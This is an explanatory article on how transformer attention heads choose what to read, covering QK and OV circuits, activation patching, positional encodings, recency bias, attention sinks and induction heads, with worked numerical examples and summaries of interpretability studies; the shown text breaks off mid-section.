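# What attention heads read for each prediction, and what that shows about a model's reasons

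## How an attention head chooses what to read

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The models behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots work this way. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which brings information from earlier in a text to the point where the model is predicting the next piece. The head computes a weight for every earlier piece, and anyone with access to the model's internals can see which pieces got the largest weights.

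Such a printout looks a lot like a list of the model's reasons. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they put examples from their model in an appendix. But pictures alone cannot establish whether the printout shows the model's reasons. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers moved from visualising attention to intervening on the heads (changing what a head does and watching the output) to establish causes. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret without knowing what a head computes.

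### From text to a prediction

Models work on tokens. A token can be a whole word or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a smaller piece of one; punctuation marks are tokens too, and a long number may come out as several. The basic training exercise is always the same: here is a run of tokens, predict the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

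$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k\mid t_{<k})$$

Here $t_k$ is the $k$-th of the text's $n$ tokens and $t_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it, so the model predicts each token from earlier tokens only.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text has one such vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream". The token's original vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

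A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes information within one position, while an attention layer moves information between positions, a distinction Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If a prediction depends on a number forty tokens back, some attention head must have carried information about that number forward, either in one step or by relay through positions in between. MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters by Elhage and colleagues' count, often process the number after it arrives, and an attention pattern shows none of that processing.

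### Queries, keys and values

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, whose entries come from training, and gets three shorter vectors. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. (A normalisation step comes first, which most analyses leave out of the formulas.) The query, key and value are

$$q_i=x_iW_Q,\qquad k_j=x_jW_K,\qquad v_j=x_jW_V.$$

The position where the head is at work supplies the query, and each position it could read from supplies a key. Their dot product is the attention score:

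$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j$$

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key.

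Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to keep them from getting too large. If the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_h$, so with 64 entries a typical score is about 8 in size. Softmax on scores that far apart would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients used in training would become tiny. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ brings the variance back to 1.

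The condition $m\le i$ under the sum restricts each position to the text up to and including itself. In practice the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and the exponential turns them into zeros.

Softmax makes attention weights always positive and makes them sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, an average of 57% of the attention went to the first token when the model was run on sentences from Wikipedia. The first token is an attention sink, meaning that it draws weight regardless of its meaning. A large weight can therefore mean that nothing in the text was relevant to the head.

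With the weights in hand, the head averages the value vectors and maps the result back to the size of the residual stream with a fourth matrix, $W_O$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_jW_O=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O.$$

The model adds this vector to the residual stream at position $i$, along with the outputs of all the other heads in the layer.

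The 2017 transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with 64-entry vectors, because a single head can produce only one average, and averaging blurs together information that should stay separate. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and they differ a good deal. Vig and Belinkov found that head 9.0 (head 0 of layer 9) gave 43% of its attention to nouns, against a mean of 21% across all heads, excluding attention to the first token. Head 8.6 picks out items in lists. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public browser for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models.

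### Two circuits in one head

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the formula for the score, where they merge into a single matrix $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$, so that $s_{ij}=x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}$. This is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in the formula for the output. They form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies or transforms from a position it attends to.

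Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model once, save every head's attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns forced into place. The second run involves only OV circuits. In a model without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, its output is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in choosing where to read.

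"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also found a kind of mistake that follows from this split. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Heads of this sort do make that mistake. The attention pattern alone would show a sensible link from "in" to "keep" and wouldn't reveal the problem.

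### A worked example

This example uses a made-up head and sentence, "In 2019 sales rose to 40, and in 2020 to". The head's queries and keys have just two entries, one for years and one for amounts. Real heads have 64 or 128 entries, without such clear meanings. To keep the arithmetic short, the example includes only three earlier tokens, "2019", "sales" and "40", and skips the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

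At the second "in" the query is (1, 0), which matches years. At the final "to" it is (0, 1), which matches amounts.

| Earlier token | Key | Score at second "in" | Weight at second "in" | Score at final "to" | Weight at final "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2019" | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "sales" | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.11 |
| "40" | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.84 |

For the second "in", the exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. For the final "to", the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, with a total of 23.80. (The last column sums to 0.99 because of rounding.) Because "40" scores two points higher than "sales", it gets more than seven times as much weight.

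The keys are the same in both cases, because the key at "40" depends only on the text up to that point. The shift from "2019" to "40" therefore comes entirely from the query.

A head computes its query from the residual stream at the current position. The word "to" by itself could introduce a place, a verb or a person, and in a model's first layer the query at "to" reflects little more than the word and its position. By a later layer, earlier heads may have added information at that position, for instance that the text has just mentioned a year and that an earlier clause contained "rose to" and a number. A query built from all this can match amounts. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when the output of earlier heads goes into a later head's query, K-composition when it goes into the keys, and V-composition when it goes into the values, so that the later head passes on what another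 head brought in. The position of "40" may by then hold something like "sales figure for 2019", so a head that attends there picks up more than a numeral. Strictly speaking, "a head attended to a token" means that it attended to the token's position.

The main difficulty is that the entries of real queries and keys have no labels. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) says that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Its method searches the queries and keys for features, which are directions that can be given a meaning such as "is a fruit" or "belongs with this name". Since a score is linear in the query, splitting the query into these directions also splits the score, so the method can give each feature's share and the part that no known feature accounts for. In the invented head, the whole score of 3 at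 the final "to" comes from the amount entry, but in a real head one should expect some of the score to be left unexplained.

### Which position does the reading

Suppose the model continues the sentence with "50". The token that attended to "40" was "to", the last token in the text, and not "50", which wasn't there yet when the head computed its weights. The query came from "to", and the head wrote its output into the residual stream at that position, from which the model computed its prediction.

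Elhage and colleagues distinguish these tokens with the notation [source]… [destination][out]. The source is the token the head reads, the destination is the token at the current position, and "out" is the next token, whose probability the head changes. In the example, these are "40", "to" and whatever comes next.

This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually look at attention on a finished text. The model can process all positions of such a text in parallel, so the attention table has a row for every token, including "50". That row shows what the head read when the model predicted the token after "50". The attention for predicting "50" itself is one row higher, in the row for "to".

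The next token therefore has no influence on what the head reads, except through what the query already encodes about it. At the second "in", the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They would be the same if the sentence had continued "and in Europe", because the calculation uses nothing to the right of "in". Training favours queries that suit the likely continuation, which after "In 2019 … and in" is probably a year, so the head reads for a year even when something else follows.

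### The highest weight and the largest contribution

What a token adds to the head's output is its weight multiplied by its value vector, and value vectors differ in size. Suppose that in the invented head the vectors, after multiplication by $W_O$, have length 2 for "2019", 10 for "sales" and 1 for "40". At the final "to" the contributions then have these lengths:

- "2019": 0.04 × 2 = 0.08
- "sales": 0.11 × 10 = 1.1
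- "40": 0.84 × 1 = 0.84

"Sales" makes the largest contribution, even though its attention weight is less than a seventh of the weight on "40". Something similar happens in real models, most visibly with the tokens that heads attend to by default. Elhage and colleagues note that the value vectors at these tokens are small, so they plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

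The vector's direction matters as well as its length, because it affects the score the model gives each token. The model computes these scores, called logits, by multiplying the final residual stream at the last position by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers wrote into it and the original token vector, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to measure how much a component contributes directly to a given token's logit.

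Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit tells us little about how likely a token is. Researchers mostly work with the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate minus that of another. If the logit of "50" is 2 higher than that of "45", the model gives "50" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of "45". Now suppose that the long vector from "sales" raises the logits of all numerals by the same amount. It makes the next token more likely to be a number but doesn't change the logit difference between "50" and "45". The shorter vector from "40" may account for all of the model's preference between those two.

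Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the rest of the model has already done. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, also recommends logit differences, partly because they can reveal components that make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that the difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that merely damages a confidently wrong model will look like an improvement. They advise checking the individual logits too.

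### Ablation and activation patching

This arithmetic doesn't show what would have happened if the head had done something else. Later layers read what the head wrote, and its indirect effects through them can be larger than its direct effect. To find out, researchers change what the head does and observe how the prediction changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version replaces the head's output with zeros. A milder version uses the head's average output over many texts, because zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network. If ablating the invented head makes the logit difference between "50" and "45" collapse, the head mattered, but the result does not show what it contributed. The head might have supplied the number 40, the information that the sentence is about money, or a constant that later layers rely on. Both versions can also push the model into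 a state it never reaches on ordinary text, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect, copies some internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. For the invented head, the second prompt could be "In 2019 sales rose to 70, and in 2020 to". The experimenter copies the head's output at the final "to" from the 70 run into the 40 run, changes nothing else, and measures the logit of "80" minus the logit of "50". If the difference rises, and the logit of "80" itself rose, then the head's output carried information about which number came earlier. The head's attention weights may well be identical in the two runs, with 0.84 on the numeral each time. Patching detects a difference in what the head moved, which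 the attention pattern could not show.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Using activity from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the activity comes from an Italian version of the original sentence instead, the experiment locates the parts that track the language, and it may not affect recall of the fact. The experiment misses any component that responds to both prompts in the same way, however much the answer depends on it.

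The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from the altered prompt into the original shows which activity is necessary to keep the original behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt shows which activity is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If the answer needs two heads together, damaging either one has a visible effect, but restoring only one does nothing. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one has no visible effect.

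Some models do have this kind of redundancy. Their backup heads do little until another head fails, then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. Ablating a head in such a model therefore understates its contribution, perhaps by a lot, though the remaining effect is usually still noticeable.

### What "the model's reason" can mean

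Suppose again that the model writes "50" and someone asks why. People give at least three kinds of answer, often without saying which they mean.

A model's reasons for a prediction may include the text it relied on, such as the "40" and the word "sales". Attention patterns seem most useful for identifying reasons of this kind, though the weight on a position is a rough guide to what the head took from it, and researchers dispute how much the weights explain.

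An explanation of a model's output may describe the computation that caused it. This includes which heads moved what information to the final position, what the MLP layers computed from it there, and what the model would have written if one of those steps had gone differently. An explanation is faithful when it matches this computation, whether or not it sounds plausible. Ablation and patching provide evidence about individual parts of the computation, usually for a narrow set of prompts.

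Someone who asks a colleague for a reason usually wants something that would justify the answer. The invented sentence "In 2019 sales rose to 40, and in 2020 to" contains no justification for "50", because nothing in it settles what sales did in 2020. Even a faithful account of every multiplication that led to "50" would give no grounds for believing the figure.

A model may also fail to use a good reason that is in the text. Suppose an earlier paragraph of the prompt gives audited 2020 sales of 50. The model could write "50" because it used that figure, or because it took the 40 from the previous year and went up to the next round number. Some attention weight on the audited figure would be only suggestive, since a head can attend to a token and take little from it. A better test is to change the audited figure to 65, run the model again and see whether it still writes "50".

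## Position and content: why recent tokens draw attention

In the sentence "In 2019 sales rose to 40, and in 2020 to", the invented head put most of its attention on "40". Suppose another amount, "35", had appeared twenty tokens earlier. If the head attends more to "40" than to "35", this may simply be because "40" is nearer. If it also attends more to "40" than to the comma that follows it, nearness can't be the reason, because the comma is nearer still, so the head must be responding to what the token is.

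The attention pattern on a single text usually isn't enough to separate the effects of position and content. Experimenters separate them by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can replace "40" with a different word and see whether the attention stays there, or move "40" further back and see whether the attention follows it. Averaging over many random orderings of the same tokens separates the effects more thoroughly. In a model's first layer, position and content may enter as separate vectors, in which case experimenters can also calculate their effects from the model's weights.

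### How position enters the score

The attention score $x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}$ has no term for the distance between positions $i$ and $j$. If two earlier positions have identical residual streams, the head gives them equal weight wherever they are, so designers have to supply information about position in some other way.

GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models use learned position vectors. GPT-2 stores one vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its context and adds the matching one to each token's vector before the first layer. This design does not itself favour near tokens, but training can give neighbouring positions similar vectors, which lets a head match a position with those around it. Training can also make the first position's vector unlike all the others.

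Meta's LLaMA models use rotary encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on the difference between the two angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. For a single pair with query (1, 0), key (3, 0) and a rotation of 0.5 radians per token, the score is 3 at distance 0, 2.6 at distance 1, 0.2 at distance 3 and −3.0 at distance 6. The pair completes a full turn after about 13 tokens. Real heads combine many pairs that turn at different speeds. When a query and key align in most pairs before rotation, near tokens tend to score highest. Training can also make them align at some other distance, such as one token back. Distance has little effect on the scores of a head that relies on the slowest pairs, so such a head can attend to the first token from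 almost anywhere.

The third method subtracts a penalty for distance. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, describe the best-known version, ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), which makes the weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}-m\,(i-j)\right).$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads. In a layer with four heads the slopes are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. Because of the exponential, whatever position adds to the score multiplies the weight. If "40" and "35" match the query equally well and "40" is 20 tokens nearer, the penalty alone gives it this advantage:

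| Slope | Weight on "40" divided by weight on "35" |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 148 |
| 1/16 | 3.5 |
| 1/64 | 1.4 |
| 1/256 | 1.1 |

If amounts have a content score of 3, as in the earlier example, and the comma has a score of 0, "40" gets nearly 16 times the comma's weight even in the head with the steepest slope, where the comma gains 0.25 by being one token nearer. This head would read the latest amount, because content scores favor amounts over the comma and the distance penalty favors "40" over "35". A head can therefore favor tokens that are both recent and numerals. GPT-2 has heads that attend to the latest numeral in a number sequence, and they could work by a similar combination, although GPT-2 has no built-in distance penalty.

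Even a transformer without any of these methods can register order, because each position reads only what came before it. Earlier theoretical work found that this restriction alone favours early tokens, whereas full models tend to favour recent ones. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each attention layer. In the paper's simplified model, the first layer leaves each position with a weighted average of its own token and all earlier ones, so two late positions have more tokens in common than a late and an early one. This overlap raises the attention score between late positions, but averaging over more tokens also shortens their vectors, which lowers the score, and the two effects cancel. LayerNorm restores the vectors to a common length, so late positions then score higher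 with each other than with early ones.

The effect is small in their simulations, which used random vectors and no trained weights. When the token vectors shared a component, as they do in trained models, the nearer of two earlier tokens got the higher second-layer score 55% to 64% of the time. With independent vectors, the figure was barely above 50%.

### GPT-2's first layer, term by term

At the input to GPT-2's first layer the residual stream is just the token's vector plus the position's vector. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to split the attention score exactly, without running the model on any text. Write $e_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ for the position vector, and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of the entries of their sum, by which LayerNorm divides. GPT-2 also adds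 a constant vector to every query, and its effect on the score enters through a vector $b$. Multiplying everything out gives six terms:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_iWe_j^{\top}+p_iWp_j^{\top}+p_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWp_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,e_j^{\top}+b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ is the head's $W_{QK}$ with the fixed parts of LayerNorm folded in.

| Term | What it depends on | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
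|---|---|---|
| $e_iWe_j^{\top}$ | both tokens | high in some heads for tokens that belong together |
| $p_iWp_j^{\top}$ | both positions | wavy, and high for near positions |
| $p_iWe_j^{\top}$, $e_iWp_j^{\top}$ | one token and one position | little effect on the weights |
| $b\,e_j^{\top}$ | the earlier token only | higher for rare tokens in several heads |
| $b\,p_j^{\top}$ | the earlier position only | rises steadily through the text |

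The last term produces a recency bias by giving later positions higher scores, regardless of the current position. A head can't read beyond the current token, so this term always favours the tokens just behind it. GPT-2 has in effect learned something close to ALiBi's linear penalty. The wavy term also favours near positions, and after the softmax the waves almost vanish, leaving most of the weight on the last few tokens.

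The token term differs more from head to head. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". For head 0.7 (layers and heads count from 0), Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the current token and ranked all 50,257 vocabulary tokens by this term. The top token was "sap", with its leading space, followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top token was "Peter". In head 0.1, the token term is highest when the earlier token is identical to the current one.

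When GPT-2 was run on web text to check the calculation, head 0.7 at position 500 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, much as its position terms predicted. Head 0.1 attended mostly to the current token itself, because its token term ranges from about −50 to over 100 and far outweighs the position terms. Whether position or content decides where a head attends can therefore differ between heads in the same layer.

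In head 0.7, the term that depends only on the earlier token had a rank correlation of −0.68 with how common that token is, so rare tokens draw extra attention whatever the current token is. An unusual number might therefore attract this head partly because it is rare. A test that replaced the number with a common word would not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being a number, so a word of similar frequency would be a better replacement.

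The exact split works only in the first layer, because by the second layer the heads have mixed information about tokens and positions in the residual stream. The two terms with $b$ also need the constant vector in the query, which newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't have.

### How the first token becomes a sink

The same formula may explain GPT-2's attention sink, at least in the first layer. The first position's vector has an exceptionally large variance, so LayerNorm divides its score by a much larger number than usual. If the score was negative, it ends up close to zero. Suppose two positions both start at −8, and LayerNorm divides an ordinary position's score by 2 and the first position's by 16. The scores become −4 and −0.5, and the first token gets 33 times the weight.

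In a long text, the steadily rising position term can lift the attention scores of nearby tokens above the first token's, so the sink may disappear from some first-layer heads. Where the sink remains, the first token adds little to the head's output. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement on GPT-2 medium, a larger version, in which the first token's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

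Sinks also form in models with a distance penalty, even though the penalty is largest for the first token. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, examined four sizes of BLOOM, an openly released model family that uses ALiBi, and found that 31% to 44% of heads gave most of their attention to the first token. In a layer of 16 heads, the affected heads are mostly numbers 9 to 15. By the paper's own formula, these have the weaker penalties, although Schallon blames ALiBi and describes them as having the steepest. The slope falls from 0.71 for head 0 to 0.0039 for head 15. At a distance of 100 tokens, head 0 subtracts 71 from the first token's score, which leaves that token almost no attention, while head 15 subtracts 0.39. It seems more likely that sinks form in these heads because the penalty is too weak to prevent them.

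### How attention falls with distance

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how much attention models give to tokens at each distance. They ran several small models on Wikipedia articles, picked 30 random positions in each text, recorded the attention weight on the token $d$ places back, and averaged over every head in every layer. The table shows how much the weight falls relative to its value at distance 5.

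| Distance | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| 95 | 91% | 87% | 81% |

In GPT-2, the mean attention weight drops from 0.018 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0015 at 80. Most of the drop comes in the first 40 or 50 tokens, and then the curve flattens. Dangal and Shakya note that attention declines more slowly in the deeper models. GPT-2 has 12 layers, LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 and OPT-1.3B has 24. But depth may not be the cause, because the models also differ in training data and the other two are ten times the size of GPT-2.

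Some of the decline follows from arithmetic, as they acknowledge. Attention weights sum to one, so GPT-2 couldn't give 0.018 to each of more than about 54 tokens. But that limit doesn't require the weight to halve between distances 5 and 10, because a head that spread its attention evenly would show no such drop.

Mean attention weight jumps at a distance of exactly 100 tokens. In GPT-2 it returns to within 15% of its value at distance 5, while in OPT it reaches about 2.6 times that value and in LLaMA about 3.7 times. Dangal and Shakya attribute the spike to the attention sink, because under their sampling scheme the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token of the text. They excluded this distance from their analysis.

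The explanation is plausible, and it requires only a few samples to land on the first token. LLaMA's mean at distance 100 is about 0.04. If the first token receives half of all attention, 8% of samples landing on it would alone produce that mean. If the sampled positions started 100 tokens into the text, shorter distances would never reach the first token, which could explain why the spike appears at 100 and not before. Recomputing the averages without the first token would test this directly.

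A mean over all heads is also a poor guide to any single head. Suppose one of GPT-2's 144 heads always puts 0.8 of its attention on the token five places back. It adds 0.0056 to the mean at distance 5, nearly a third of the mean at that distance. Suppose another head always puts 0.8 on an earlier mention of the current name, which could be anywhere in the last 400 tokens. Its average weight at any one distance is only 0.002, and after averaging over 144 heads it adds 0.000014, less than 1% of the mean at distance 80. The second head may be the one that finds the answer, but it barely changes the curve. Even a curve for that head alone would be low and flat, unless the experimenter measured distance from the matching name.

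Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the decline in attention limits what a model can retrieve. They gave models four sentences with invented names and checked whether the right name outranked the other three. OPT succeeded in 36% of trials when the relevant sentence was 10 tokens back and in 84% when it was 80 back; LLaMA-3.2-1B went from 35.5% to 58.5%. LLaMA did worse and its attention also falls more steeply, so the gap between the models is consistent with the decline determining retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya present it as their best evidence against that idea. The improvement within each model is harder to reconcile with the idea, but moving the relevant sentence also changed the spacing between the four sentences, which may have made the task easier.

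### Recency and order during training

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch and tracked how their attention heads came to respond to position. Their test text was a dataset's 500 most common tokens in random order, then repeated in the same order. For each token in the second copy, they recorded the attention scores on every token in the first copy, and they averaged these scores over ten random orders. Because each word appears in different places across the orders, this removes most of the effect of meaning and leaves the effect of position.

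After training, attention in most heads depended to some extent on position. In the version trained on Wikipedia text, heads in early layers attended more to recent tokens or the start of the text. Many heads in later layers attended more to recent tokens and also had a sharp peak just after the earlier copy of the current token. To measure recency separately from that peak, Mistry and colleagues left out the 50 tokens on either side of that earlier copy and fitted a straight line to the rest. In the heads with a peak, the slope was zero before training because the position vectors were random at the start. It reached 0.0015 per token after 1,000 training steps and levelled off at about 0.003 after 3,000.

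They also trained models with the position vectors multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Doubling the vectors raised the slope from 0.0029 to 0.0053. Removing them brought the slope to zero in the heads with a peak, though a few other heads kept a weak preference for recent tokens. All five models predicted text about equally well, so at this scale a head's recency bias can apparently be much stronger or weaker without affecting how well the model predicts.

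The peak comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, so it has little to do with recency. Position matters to these heads as distance from the match, and their attention falls off within about two to four tokens after it. The model's predictions also favored the token after the match. When the researchers ended a random list with one of its own tokens, the probability of the token that had followed it in the list rose about tenfold during training. Ablating the induction heads, around 5% of all heads, removed the effect.

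In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for the following token in several larger open models. Removing induction heads reduced it substantially, while removing random heads did not. Mechanisms other than attention can also produce this effect. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports it in state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

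### Adding a recency bias to match human readers

Interest in recency comes partly from comparisons with people. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 volunteers passages that repeated two to four times and asked them at intervals to guess the next word. For one passage, the correlation between GPT-2's word-by-word accuracy and theirs fell from 0.87 on the first showing to 0.05 by the third. People improved a little with each repetition, whereas GPT-2 copied the passage almost perfectly after seeing it once.

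Vaidya and colleagues then added a recency bias to the attention scores of every head in one layer at a time. For a token $k$ places back, the bias was $\alpha_h k^{-\exp(\beta_h)}$, which follows the power law by which human memory fades. They fitted $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$ for each head to the guesses on one passage and tested the result on the others. In the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, where induction heads first appear, the bias raised the correlation with people on repeated text by 0.2. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by more than 40%. The ninth layer offered a better compromise, with perplexity rising by about 15%. Changing layers without induction heads also produced small gains, so the result doesn't show that those heads alone cause the difference from people.

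Clark and colleagues later tested whether a recency bias helps small transformers predict how long people take to read each word. Adding the bias to an already trained model made the overall fit worse. Training a model with ALiBi from the start improved the fit compared with using no bias. They attribute part of this gain to ALiBi's different slopes, which let some heads reach far back while others stay local.

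*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found nearly the opposite for reading times. Its models also trained with a decaying memory, plus a buffer of three to seven words that didn't decay. They learned language better than ordinary transformers but predicted reading times worse. The two studies used different forms of decay and different training texts, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

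## Repeating a name: heads that find the earlier match

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head could produce this by attending from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copying it. But the query comes from the second "Aunt", which has nothing obvious in common with "Sally". It matches the first "Aunt", and the head has to attend to the token right after it.

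In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how a head can find the earlier match in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) follows such heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

### Two heads in sequence

An attention score depends only on the residual streams at two positions. At the input to the first layer, the residual stream at "Sally" contains nothing about the word before it, so no first-layer head can pick out "the token that came after Aunt". Two heads in different layers can do it together:

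1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends one place back and writes into the residual stream that the token before this one was "Aunt". It does the same at every other position, so each token carries a mark of its predecessor.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current token. The key at "Sally" contains the mark "Aunt", so the two match and the head attends to "Sally".
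3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

Write $e_j$ for the vector of the token at position $j$ and $M$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous token, and if we ignore everything else in the first layer, the residual stream at $j$ becomes $e_j+e_{j-1}M$. Taking the query from the current token alone, the induction head's score is

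$$s_{ij}=e_iW_{QK}e_j^{\top}+e_iW_{QK}M^{\top}e_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

The second term compares the current token with the token immediately before position $j$. For induction, the matrix $W_{QK}M^{\top}$ has to give high values when those two tokens are the same. This is called K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's key.

Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of induction heads for matching and copying. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should an OV matrix that copies tokens. All the induction heads in their model scored near the maximum on both tests, although the researchers call the eigenvalue test an imperfect summary. They also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing English doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier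 match. When there was no earlier match, they attended to the first token and did almost nothing.

The induction head's attention pattern shows fairly accurately what the head copied, but it may give no weight to the first "Aunt", even though that token determined where the head attended. Someone looking only at this pattern would miss the previous-token head. They might also dismiss that head as uninteresting if they looked at it alone, because it attends one place back on every text.

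A different mechanism, which uses position vectors, can produce the same pattern, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends there. An experimenter could tell the two mechanisms apart by disrupting the earlier head's output at one position at a time. Disrupting it at "Sally" should break the first mechanism, and disrupting it at the second "Aunt" should break the GPT-2 one.

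### What the heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues couldn't identify the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token after the earlier match and raise that token's logit.

They then measured how much models gain from a longer context by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4, so the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

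To test whether the shifted key was what one-layer models lacked, they built it into the architecture. Each head's key became a mixture of the key at its own position and the one before:

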